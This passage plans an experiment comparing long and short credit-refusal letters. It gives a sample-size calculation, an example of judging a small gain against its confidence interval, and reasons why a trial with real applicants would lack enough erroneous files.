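The three letters and two kinds of file make six groups of 210 people each. That is enough for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the main outcome, after correcting for comparing the long letter with each of the other two. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) describes a similar calculation, with the same 80% chance and a correction for three comparisons.

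Suppose 113 of the 210 people with the long letter report the wrong entry, compared with 105 of the 210 with the short one. The gain is 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −6 to 13, so the long letter has failed, even if nearly everyone calls it clear and helpful. The lender should set this rule before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to treat praise for the letter as evidence that it worked.

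A trial with real applicants would be more realistic but probably too small. The lender refuses about 300 people a month. If 1% of entries were wrong, as in Rudin's example, about 35 of the 900 files from three months would contain a mistake, too few to compare the letters reliably. Staff would also have to check all 900 files against the unpaid bills to find the mistakes, and they could then correct them without waiting for an applicant to read a letter and call.
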